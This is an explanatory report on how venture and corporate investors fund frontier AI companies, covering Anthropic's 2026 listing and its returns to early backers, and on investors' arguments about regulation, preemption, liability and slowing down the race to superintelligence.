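# Venture capital and the race to build superintelligence: what AI investors gain and how they influence US policy

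## How AI companies are funded and how venture investors make money

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The companies most likely to build it are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The AI race is the competition among these companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first.

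Google and Meta can pay for the race to build superintelligence largely out of advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic started with no such income. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A company losing that much money has to keep selling shares to outsiders.

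People disagree about whether those outsiders' search for returns makes the race more dangerous, and three terms often come up in the debate. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price, such as the harm an AI accident does to people who never bought the product or the shares. Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve an industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

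### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm pools other people's money, buys shares in young private companies and profits when it sells those shares. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, sovereign funds and wealthy families. They promise a fixed sum when a fund opens and pay it in as the managers call for it. They can lose no more than they put in, and the managers choose the companies.

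The managers commonly charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the money investors have promised and keep about 20% of any profit. A fund usually runs for about ten years. The managers buy most of their stakes in the first few years, then spend the rest supporting the companies and selling the stakes. Sought-after firms charge more, and fees often shrink as a fund ages, but the pattern is stable enough to use in an example.

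In a hypothetical $1 billion fund, the managers draw $200 million in fees over ten years and invest the other $800 million, putting $40 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve companies fail outright. Seven return only what the fund invested in them, a total of $280 million. The fund's stake in the last company grows fiftyfold and brings in $2 billion. The fund ends with $2.28 billion, a profit of $1.28 billion. The managers keep a fifth of that profit, $256 million, and the limited partners receive about $2.02 billion, about twice their money. Without the one big winner, the limited partners would have got back $280 million of their $1 billion, and the managers would still have collected their $200 million in fees.

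Investors call this lopsidedness the power law of returns, meaning that a few investments produce most of a fund's profit. A firm that misses the big winner of its decade cannot make up for it with modest successes. This is why Menlo Ventures, a Californian firm, invested in Anthropic in 2023 even though the company had no revenue and sought a valuation in the billions. Menlo partner Matt Murphy told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the firm could hardly lead in AI without backing one of the leading companies.

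A venture firm's gains exist only on paper until it sells its shares in a startup. It can sell them privately to another investor, on what is called the secondary market. It can sell when a larger company buys the whole startup. Or it can wait for an initial public offering (IPO), in which the startup lists on a stock exchange and its shares become easy to sell. Many startups go bankrupt before any of these happens.

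### Who else buys the shares

Venture firms supply only part of the money. Some comes from strategic investors, which are companies that buy shares in an AI company and also do business with it. Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to add up to $20 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Google has committed up to $40 billion and supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity. A strategic investor can profit from both its shares and the AI company's payments for its services. If those payments are large enough, it can accept a poor return on the shares, which a venture firm cannot. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026),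 a Bloomberg report, notes concern that such circular deals prop up the AI boom.

Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states. Singapore's GIC had put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, for about 1% of the company. Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. These funds don't have to close after ten years, so they can wait longer than a venture fund. Some are also limited partners in venture funds, so their money can reach the same company both directly and through a venture fund.

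SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with xAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, and Anthropic followed in November. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy and sell shares in a frontier AI company, but public shareholders don't have much say in how the company is run. At Anthropic, for example, the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes.

Besides venture firms, large asset managers and hedge funds such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Coatue, which used to wait until companies went public, now buy shares before then. Press reports often call anyone who buys private shares a venture investor, and official statistics define the term almost as broadly.

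### How much money, and to whom

Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI firms worldwide in 2025, according to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* by the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries that collects economic statistics. AI's share of all venture investment was 61%, up from 30% in 2022. In the United States alone, the share was 64.5%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's lobby group.

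AI's share of venture funding doubled and became dominant mainly because funding for other companies shrank. AI firms raised $257.3 billion in 2021, and after a dip they raised almost exactly the same amount in 2025. Over the same years, venture funding for all other companies fell from more than $540 billion to under $170 billion.

The money is also increasingly concentrated in large deals. Deals above $100 million made up 73% of the total value in 2025, and the five largest totaled nearly $63 billion. The median deal was $5 million. The OECD's figures include investments by the venture arms of large corporations but exclude what public companies spend on their own AI work, so they omit most of Google's and Meta's AI spending.

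The funding rounds of 2026 are much larger. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The "pre-money" valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new investment, was $730 billion. By March the total had reached $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The March total evidently includes the February money, since $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion. About nine-tenths of the largest private funding round on record came from three corporations. OpenAI had set the previous record a year earlier, when it raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation.

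Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Together with OpenAI's $122 billion round, the three rounds total $217 billion, more than four-fifths of what AI firms worldwide raised from venture investors in all of 2025.

xAI raised $20 billion, of which $3 billion came in February 2026 from Humain, a Saudi Arabian AI company whose stake was to convert into SpaceX shares after the merger. Startups founded expressly to build superintelligence have raised far less. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 with no plan to sell anything else first, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

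Investor demand had weakened by the autumn. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but in November it settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion and a smaller sum, which Interfax-Ukraine reports was $15 billion.

The size of Anthropic's funding rounds and the price of its shares have moved together. The table below combines the funding rounds in Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* with share prices from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* and, for the early 2024 round, from Forge's *Anthropic IPO*. The 2023 price comes from HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, a Romanian profile of the investor who led that round. All prices are adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026.

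| Date | Raised | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $450 million | about $4.5 billion | about $1.10 |
| Early 2024 | $750 million | about $18 billion | $3.00 |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $58.90 |
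| November 2026 (listing) | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 |

### The Anthropic listing of 19 November 2026

Anthropic set its offering price at $83 a share on the evening of 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares (Nairametrics, *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option*, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

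The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its future bills were larger, with $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.1 trillion on outstanding shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted. Outstanding shares are those that somebody already owns. The fully diluted count adds every share the company would have to issue if staff exercised their options and holders of other rights converted them. News reports mix the two valuations. The figures at $83 are scaled down from those at the first day's closing price of $97.17, which were about $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

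The gap is close to 5 billion shares, and staff account for much of it. They held about 1.8 billion options, at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

Five venture firms illustrate what the listing was worth to investors who bought early, late or very late. Each multiple is one reported figure divided by another.

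| Firm | First bought | Paid in total | Value at $83 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark Capital | May 2023 | $777 million | $9–11 billion | 12–14 |
| Menlo Ventures | 2023 | over $1 billion | about $23 billion | just over 20 |
| Lightspeed | Early 2024 | about $3.5 billion | about $25 billion | 7 |
| Iconiq | September 2025 | over $6 billion | about $25 billion | 4 |
| Sequoia Capital | February 2026 | $3 billion | $4–10 billion | 1.4–3.2 |

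Spark led the May 2023 round, when most venture firms preferred OpenAI or disliked how much capital Anthropic needed, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Private Equity International's *Spark Capital poised to see about 12x return on $777m Anthropic bet* uses the prospectus to calculate a multiple that implies a stake worth a little over $9 billion. According to HotNews.ro, the Financial Times valued the stake at about $11 billion after the listing. Most of the gain came from Spark's first $75 million, about a tenth of its total investment, which bought some 68 million shares at about $1.10 each. At the offering price, those shares were worth around $5.7 billion, more than half the value of the stake. The $700 million Spark invested later earned a good but much smaller return.

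After a small first purchase, Menlo led the next round with a check of $500 million, according to The Business Times. It ended up with the largest multiple of the five. Lightspeed also invested in the round Menlo led, and then led the March 2025 round. Reports differ on whether Lightspeed owns slightly more or slightly less than 2% of the company.

Iconiq, which manages the fortunes of Mark Zuckerberg and other wealthy people, declined to invest in Anthropic in early 2025 but changed its mind two months later. It led the September round, investing $3 billion, when its largest deal until then had been $455 million. The delay was costly because Anthropic's share price had risen two and a half times between the two rounds.

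Sequoia, one of the best-known venture firms, declined to invest until February 2026. Its stake must have been worth between $4.2 billion and $9.6 billion at the offering. The low figure assumes it invested all $3 billion at May's price, and the high figure assumes it invested it all at February's. The Business Times reports a stake of roughly 1%, which seems too high, since 1% of the fully diluted company would have been worth about $15 billion.

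None of these firms had cashed out. Among existing shareholders, only the founders sold in the offering, and lockup agreements bar the venture firms from selling for a set period. Menlo expects to make a few of its limited partners more than $1 billion each, but the sum depends on the share price when the lockup ends. The price fell to about $85 on the second day of trading, close to where the offering had started (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). The same article puts the combined stake of Amazon and Google at about $316 billion, several times that of the five venture firms.

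### Why an investor gains less than the valuation suggests

Notable Capital, an early-stage firm, bought into Anthropic in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. By the time Anthropic went public, its valuation had reached $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Notable's investment had grown to about 15 times its original value, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which retells reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. The investment grew less than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares, which diluted Notable's stake.

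A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. When a company issues new shares, the number goes up, and the valuation rises with it even if the price stands still. An investor who bought earlier still owns the same shares and gains only from the price:

rise in valuation = rise in share price × rise in number of shares

Notable's round priced a share at $5.61 and the listing priced it at $83, so Notable's shares were worth 14.8 times what it paid. The company's valuation rose 24.4 times, from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion, because the number of shares also grew. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 11 billion shares at Notable's round and about 18 billion at the listing, 1.65 times as many.

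The comparison holds only if both valuations count shares the same way. Private rounds conventionally use the fully diluted share count, and Anthropic's appear to have done so. A valuation of $965 billion at $58.90 a share implies 16.4 billion shares, well above the about 13.4 billion outstanding even after the listing added new ones.

Anthropic sold roughly 4.6 billion of the 7 billion extra shares to investors in the three later private rounds and at the listing. Most of the rest probably went to staff, to companies that held notes convertible into stock, and to a public-benefit subsidiary, which received 847 million shares. This dilution did not by itself harm Notable, because each later group of buyers paid more per share than Notable had, and their cash funded the growth that raised the price. But the company's valuation rose 24 times, and anyone who assumes its backers did equally well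 will overstate their gains by more than half.

Faisal's headline wrongly includes GIC and the Scottish asset manager Baillie Gifford among the investors with a 15-fold gain. Both first bought in September 2025 at $14.10, and the price rose less than sixfold from there.

Notable also illustrates the power law. It put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into Anthropic, which puzzled many of its limited partners. At a 15-fold return, this investment alone could pay back 1.5 times the American part of the fund, regardless of how Notable's other investments perform.

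### How early-stage firms write billion-dollar checks

A venture fund's contract with its limited partners usually caps the share of the fund that can go into any one company. The cap protects the limited partners from a manager who becomes too attached to one startup. It also prevents a $1 billion fund from putting $750 million into Anthropic.

Venture firms get around the cap with a special-purpose vehicle, a one-off fund that holds shares in a single company. The firm secures the right to buy a set amount of stock in a funding round, and its main fund buys as much as the cap allows. The firm then sets up the vehicle as a separate legal entity and invites its limited partners, and sometimes outside investors, to put money in. The vehicle buys the remaining stock, and when it sells, it pays out the proceeds and closes. The managers normally keep a share of this profit too.

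Menlo considered Anthropic too young for its fund for mature companies and too expensive for its fund for young ones, so it raised a $750 million vehicle from its limited partners. Most of Menlo's investment in Anthropic may have come from that vehicle. Sol Bier's firm, Factorial Funds, had only a tiny fund of friends' and relatives' money before it raised $50 million to join Anthropic's May 2023 round. In all, Factorial paid about $565 million for 115.4 million shares, which were worth $9.6 billion at the offering price.

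Investors in such a vehicle give up the main protection of a venture fund, which is that gains on one company can cover losses on another. Some vehicles are also several steps removed from the company. Before the listing, holders of Anthropic shares were marketing pieces of their stakes through special-purpose vehicles, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Anthropic had warned that it would treat any unapproved transfer as void.

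Success has made the funds larger. Over the past year Lightspeed raised more than $9 billion and Menlo more than $3 billion, a record for each. Murphy says that venture firms would have considered a $5 billion sale enormous three or four years ago, and that many now aim for $50 billion to $100 billion or more. Lightspeed's Ravi Mhatre, with a $25 billion stake, says venture investing is no longer "a volume game". Murphy also thinks that putting large sums into high-risk companies is usually a poor formula for venture investing, and calls the practice "rampant". Michael Ewens, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects the old model of small, early checks to survive, and regards the cost of getting AI going as an aberration.

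## The investors' case for building fast with few new rules

A few venture investors make the best-known public case for building AI quickly under few new rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Californian firm. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026. All three want the government to punish people who do harm with AI, but they don't want it to approve models before companies release them. Omri Drory, a partner at NFX, which backs very young companies, argues for investing in the run-up to superintelligence.

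### Delay costs lives and growth

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life and that human intelligence produced modern medicine and wealth. He reasons that AI adds to the intelligence people can use, so getting it sooner means getting its benefits sooner, and he calls building it a moral obligation. In a manifesto that October he went further, writing that any slowing of AI would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

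Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) also argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* that American productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did before, despite computers and the internet. They say that when growth is slow, one group can gain only at another's expense, which sours politics. They want startups to restore growth.

Andreessen also expects AI to create jobs, because when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things that someone has to produce. If AI did replace all human labor, he argues, prices would fall almost to zero and everyone would live well. But a person with no wages and no shares would need some other income to buy even very cheap goods.

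A columnist in Fortune (2023) objected that Andreessen counts the lives AI might save but not the lives it might end. About 60 million people die each year. For a rough comparison, suppose AI could prevent all of those deaths, far more than it plausibly could. A one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion people is 60 million. Andreessen's argument therefore works only if the risk of extinction is close to zero or if delay would do almost nothing to reduce it.

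Andreessen thinks the risk of AI causing human extinction is close to zero. He argues that AI isn't alive and has no goals, and that people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. His own firm has since undercut that last point. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control. Some people who build AI also see far more danger than Andreessen does. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That estimate covers more than extinction.

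Drory's NFX essay, *The Case for Venture Capital in the Age of Superintelligence*, treats superintelligence as inevitable and possible as early as 2027, but argues that investors can still influence what it does first. Drory writes that a superintelligent model would not cure cancer on its first day without patient data, a route through drug regulators and a network of doctors, which companies need years to build. He calls early-stage investing society's "targeting system" because it determines which industries will be ready. He also promises readers good returns, and expects superintelligence to make the power law of returns even steeper.

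This weakens the claim that delaying AI causes deaths, although Drory doesn't draw that conclusion. If the bottlenecks for a cure are data, trials and approvals, finishing the model a few months later may barely delay the cure.

### China will lead if the United States slows down

Andreessen's essay calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. He argues that China's government wants to use AI to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. He concludes that the United States should develop and deploy AI as fast as possible.

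In June 2026, Sacks also warned that the US could lose its AI lead through overregulation, putting that lead at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Vinod Khosla, who invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, harshly criticizes Trump but agrees with him about China. In Dagens' *Techno-economic war*, Khosla argues that the country that wins in AI will also win economically and gain influence across Asia, Latin America and Europe.

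This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a short delay. A country six months ahead can spend two months testing a model and still be four months ahead, provided its rival doesn't speed up or steal the model. The American lead may be smaller than Sacks thinks, though. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models (those anyone can download), many of them Chinese, only 4.4 months behind the top American proprietary ones. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to slow development enough for safety work to keep up, and also wants democratic countries to stay ahead of China.

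An AI model that its makers can't control is dangerous wherever it is built, so the United States would still face that danger if it won the race. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, calls losing the race a "nightmare". But in EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, he also warns of mass job losses and biological weapons if the United States presses ahead without safeguards.

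The investors also assume that China would not slow down in return. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. Beijing has said that "vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Neither Sacks's prediction nor Beijing's statement is strong evidence of how China would respond to a serious offer that both sides could verify.

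### Approval would protect the biggest companies

Andreessen and Horowitz call startups "Little Tech," as opposed to Big Tech. They say a successful startup grows into a dominant company and then lobbies for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, an idea borrowed from economics. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because it closed down their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and companies that want protection from competition as the bootleggers, and he expects the bootleggers to get their way. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in big banks, but they grew much bigger afterward. That doesn't prove the law made them grow, and several had already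 taken over failing rivals during the 2008 crisis.

Sacks makes the same argument against a proposal, supported by Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for an organization that would test frontier models before release. The two supporters compare it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks says the self-regulation is a "fig leaf" for a new government regulator, and in August 2026 he called the plan a "DMV for AI". Departments of motor vehicles are the state offices that issue driving licenses, and Americans joke about their queues.

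The partisan website Freedom Bunker quotes him as reasoning that companies would finish their models and then wait in line for a test. He points out that the federal agencies for drugs and aviation take years to approve new products. He argues that China would win because its companies would not have to wait, and that the system would turn into "pure regulatory capture".

By November, Sacks was also predicting that officials with power over AI releases would use it to make companies suppress opinions the government dislikes, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Andreessen gave a similar warning in 2023, based on his experience of fights over social media content. The risk is real, but it depends on how Congress writes the law. Under a bill that senators of both parties were negotiating before the midterm elections,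 the government could block models it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court, where an official who had blocked a model for its opinions would have to defend that choice.

Even without an approval system, the government can block models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. Sacks defended the administration the next day. An approval process might be slow, but it could give companies a published standard and more notice.

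Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. Its co-founder Jack Clark has argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Such exemptions answer much of Sacks's complaint, since a startup that builds an app on someone else's model could avoid the tests entirely. Companies that train frontier models already spend billions on computing, so the cost of testing is unlikely to keep newcomers out.

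Mid-sized companies have more to fear, because a growing startup might cross the threshold long before it could afford a large compliance team. Mint reports that analysts at PitchBook, which tracks private investment, think outside audits and complicated rules could shut out startups that make open-weight models.

Andreessen's suspicion of bootleggers also applies to a16z, which earns more if the startups it invests in face fewer rules. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argues that the Little Tech agenda protects the firm's investments from regulators who police fraud. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds the Little Tech slogan hollow because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. The firm's financial interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Andreessen says his own opponents' arguments deserve an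 answer on their merits.

### Small firms can't follow fifty sets of state rules

a16z wants Congress to pass a law that preempts, or overrides, state rules on how companies build AI models. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, says that Texas and California didn't set American policy in the space race. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argues that a company can't sensibly offer a different product each time a customer crosses a state line. A large company may have hundreds of lawyers to deal with conflicting rules, but a startup may have none and has to take engineers off its product to comply. On the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault says that some companies in a16z's portfolio don't have a general counsel.

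A second worry is that one large state could set the rules for everyone. a16z names California, New York, Texas and Florida as states that could. Few companies could afford to give up their customers in any of them.

Under a16z's roadmap, states could still regulate how people use AI, including in consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and state courts could still hear injury claims. This makes the proposal more moderate, but it also weakens the argument that it would help small firms. Most AI startups build on models trained by larger companies, so the laws that affect them most are about use, and those could still differ in all fifty states. The main relief would go to companies that train models, and some state laws on training don't affect small developers anyway. California's 2025 law, for example, requires safety reports only from developers of highly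 advanced models, according to The Daily Upside.

Preemption also leaves a gap if Congress blocks state rules without writing its own. Clark says Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and supported California's law only because Congress had not produced one. Perault sees some merit in a temporary ban on state rules, which would give lawmakers time to gather evidence. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Nearly 300 state lawmakers later signed a Republican-written letter against such limits.

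### The courts can punish harm afterward

Andreessen says every proposed misuse of AI he knows of is already illegal. Hacking the Pentagon is a crime whether or not the hacker uses AI. In its roadmap, a16z asks Congress to state clearly that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to AI, and to give enforcement agencies more money and technical staff.

These proposals mostly target people who misuse AI. Sacks puts more weight on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He told OpenAI and Anthropic that they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former government official, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that judges can already hold AI companies responsible under ordinary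 law, because those companies have traditionally lacked the federal protection that shields internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post.

Liability can make companies more careful because they have to pay for the harm they cause to others. It also lets them look for the cheapest way to prevent an accident instead of working through a regulator's checklist.

But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $10 billion on preventing the accident, while spending up to $100 billion would be worthwhile for society. Its shareholders are even better protected, since they can lose only what they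 invested.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams takes this objection further. Insurance, compensation funds and lawsuits work only if money can make up for the harm afterward. After a catastrophe that killed most people, few would be left to sue and no company could pay them. The article therefore calls for licensing and independent tests before release. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but insurers can run out of money too.

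Liability also works less well when victims have trouble proving their case. The European Union will make that easier from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Victims will then not have to prove that the company was careless. The a16z roadmap is gentler on companies and would have judges in negligence cases take account of safeguards that a company adopted in good faith. That may be fair to a careful startup, but if lawsuits are to take the place of an approval system, weaker liability leaves the public with less protection.

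### Sacks's challenge to slow down without permission

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to pace their progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. Sacks replied "go ahead" on 13 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without asking anyone if their unreleased models were too dangerous. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. He also argued that slowing down would be good business, because customers want reliable products. If the companies refused, he would take it as proof that they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the elections.

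The next day he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or "step aside" (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). He also said that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a new law. In November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because of concerns about security and whether the model would behave as intended. Companies that warn of catastrophe while building at full speed do owe the public an explanation.

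One explanation is that a company may achieve little by slowing down alone. If Anthropic stops, its customers can move to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and one of those companies may build the dangerous model anyway. Every company might prefer a general slowdown and still be unwilling to go first. A joint agreement could solve this, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Sacks tells the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, and also to stop asking for the legal change that could make such an agreement legally safe to sign. a16z accepts that antitrust law can get in the way of safety on a narrower problem. Its roadmap asks for exceptions so AI companies can share information about criminals who misuse their models.

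The challenge also fits poorly with what Sacks says about China. In the CBS interview he warned that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development. If so, it would do the same if the pause were voluntary. A defender of Sacks could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown the moment a rival catches up, while Congress may take years to change a law. That is a fair argument for flexible rules, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that any slowdown would let China win the race.

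### Where investors disagree

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the venture industry's lobby group, lists frontier model safety first among the issues a national AI strategy should address. It also wants consumer protection and "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test new products under looser rules for a limited time. It supports "targeted" preemption where appropriate. This position allows for safety rules that Sacks would reject, but the group doesn't say which ones it would accept.

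a16z itself now asks for more than Andreessen did in 2023, when he saw no need for new laws against misuse. Besides federal testing for catastrophic risks, its roadmap supports extra protections for children and a short public fact sheet for each of the more powerful models. The sheet would cover matters such as who built the model, what it is for and when its training data ends. It would not have to include safety test results, and nothing in the plan would let the government stop a release. The firm says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, which gives it a reason to want safe products and lasting markets.

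Khosla disagrees with Andreessen about how to share the gains. Andreessen trusts competition to spread them, because he thinks a company makes the most money by selling cheaply to as many people as possible. In *When Robots Take Over (Ep. 479)*, Khosla and Harris discussed a trillion-dollar policy framework to redistribute AI's gains. Khosla wants the United States to win the race as much as Andreessen does, but he expects the government to have a lot to do afterward.

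## The critics' case that short-term gain drives the race

Andreessen trusts competition to spread AI's benefits, but Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists warning about superintelligence, think competition for profit leads companies to neglect safety. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

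### What Hinton and Russell said

In his three-paragraph Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024), Hinton said that people have no idea whether they can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. He added that companies "motivated by short-term profits" would not make safety their top priority when creating them. He said there was already evidence of this but didn't describe it.

The following August he explained whom he meant, saying that "for the owners of the companies", short-term profits drive the research (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He said researchers mostly work on problems that make them curious and don't start by asking what will happen to humanity. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humans after it becomes superintelligent at 10% to 20%.

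Hinton's complaint covers anyone who owns an AI company. He spent ten years at Google, which doesn't rely on venture firms, so his experience is weak evidence about venture capital in particular. He has also blamed "the capitalist system" for the jobs he expects AI to destroy, according to Fortune (2026). This complaint is about who gets the gains from AI, and it would apply even if the technology were perfectly safe.

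Russell's remark is more directly about investors. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP, "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm", but said they could not do so "unilaterally". The reports paraphrase his reason rather than quote it. The AFP story carried by Courthouse News says that investors would fire them, and *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) adds that competitors would quickly take their place. Russell said that some of the executives had told him this privately and others had said it in public, but neither report names an executive who blamed investors.

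An earlier interview, Whitworth's (2025) *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, points to rivals instead. In it, Russell said one chief executive had described an arms race that no company could leave and only government could stop. Founders who hold a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's do, can slow down even if investors object, but their control doesn't help much if rivals are the obstacle. Russell puts much of the blame on governments, which he accuses of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

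### The campaign against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes the text and notes that AI companies had ignored an earlier call to stop building more powerful systems. In *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim lists Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and the Pope's AI adviser among the supporters.

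The signers didn't mention profits or investors, so someone could support the ban while thinking that national rivalry or scientific ambition drives the race. Their demand for public support resembles an argument by the philosopher and journalist Émile Torres, who in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) accuses AI companies of claiming to respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. This objection would apply even to a company that never made a profit.

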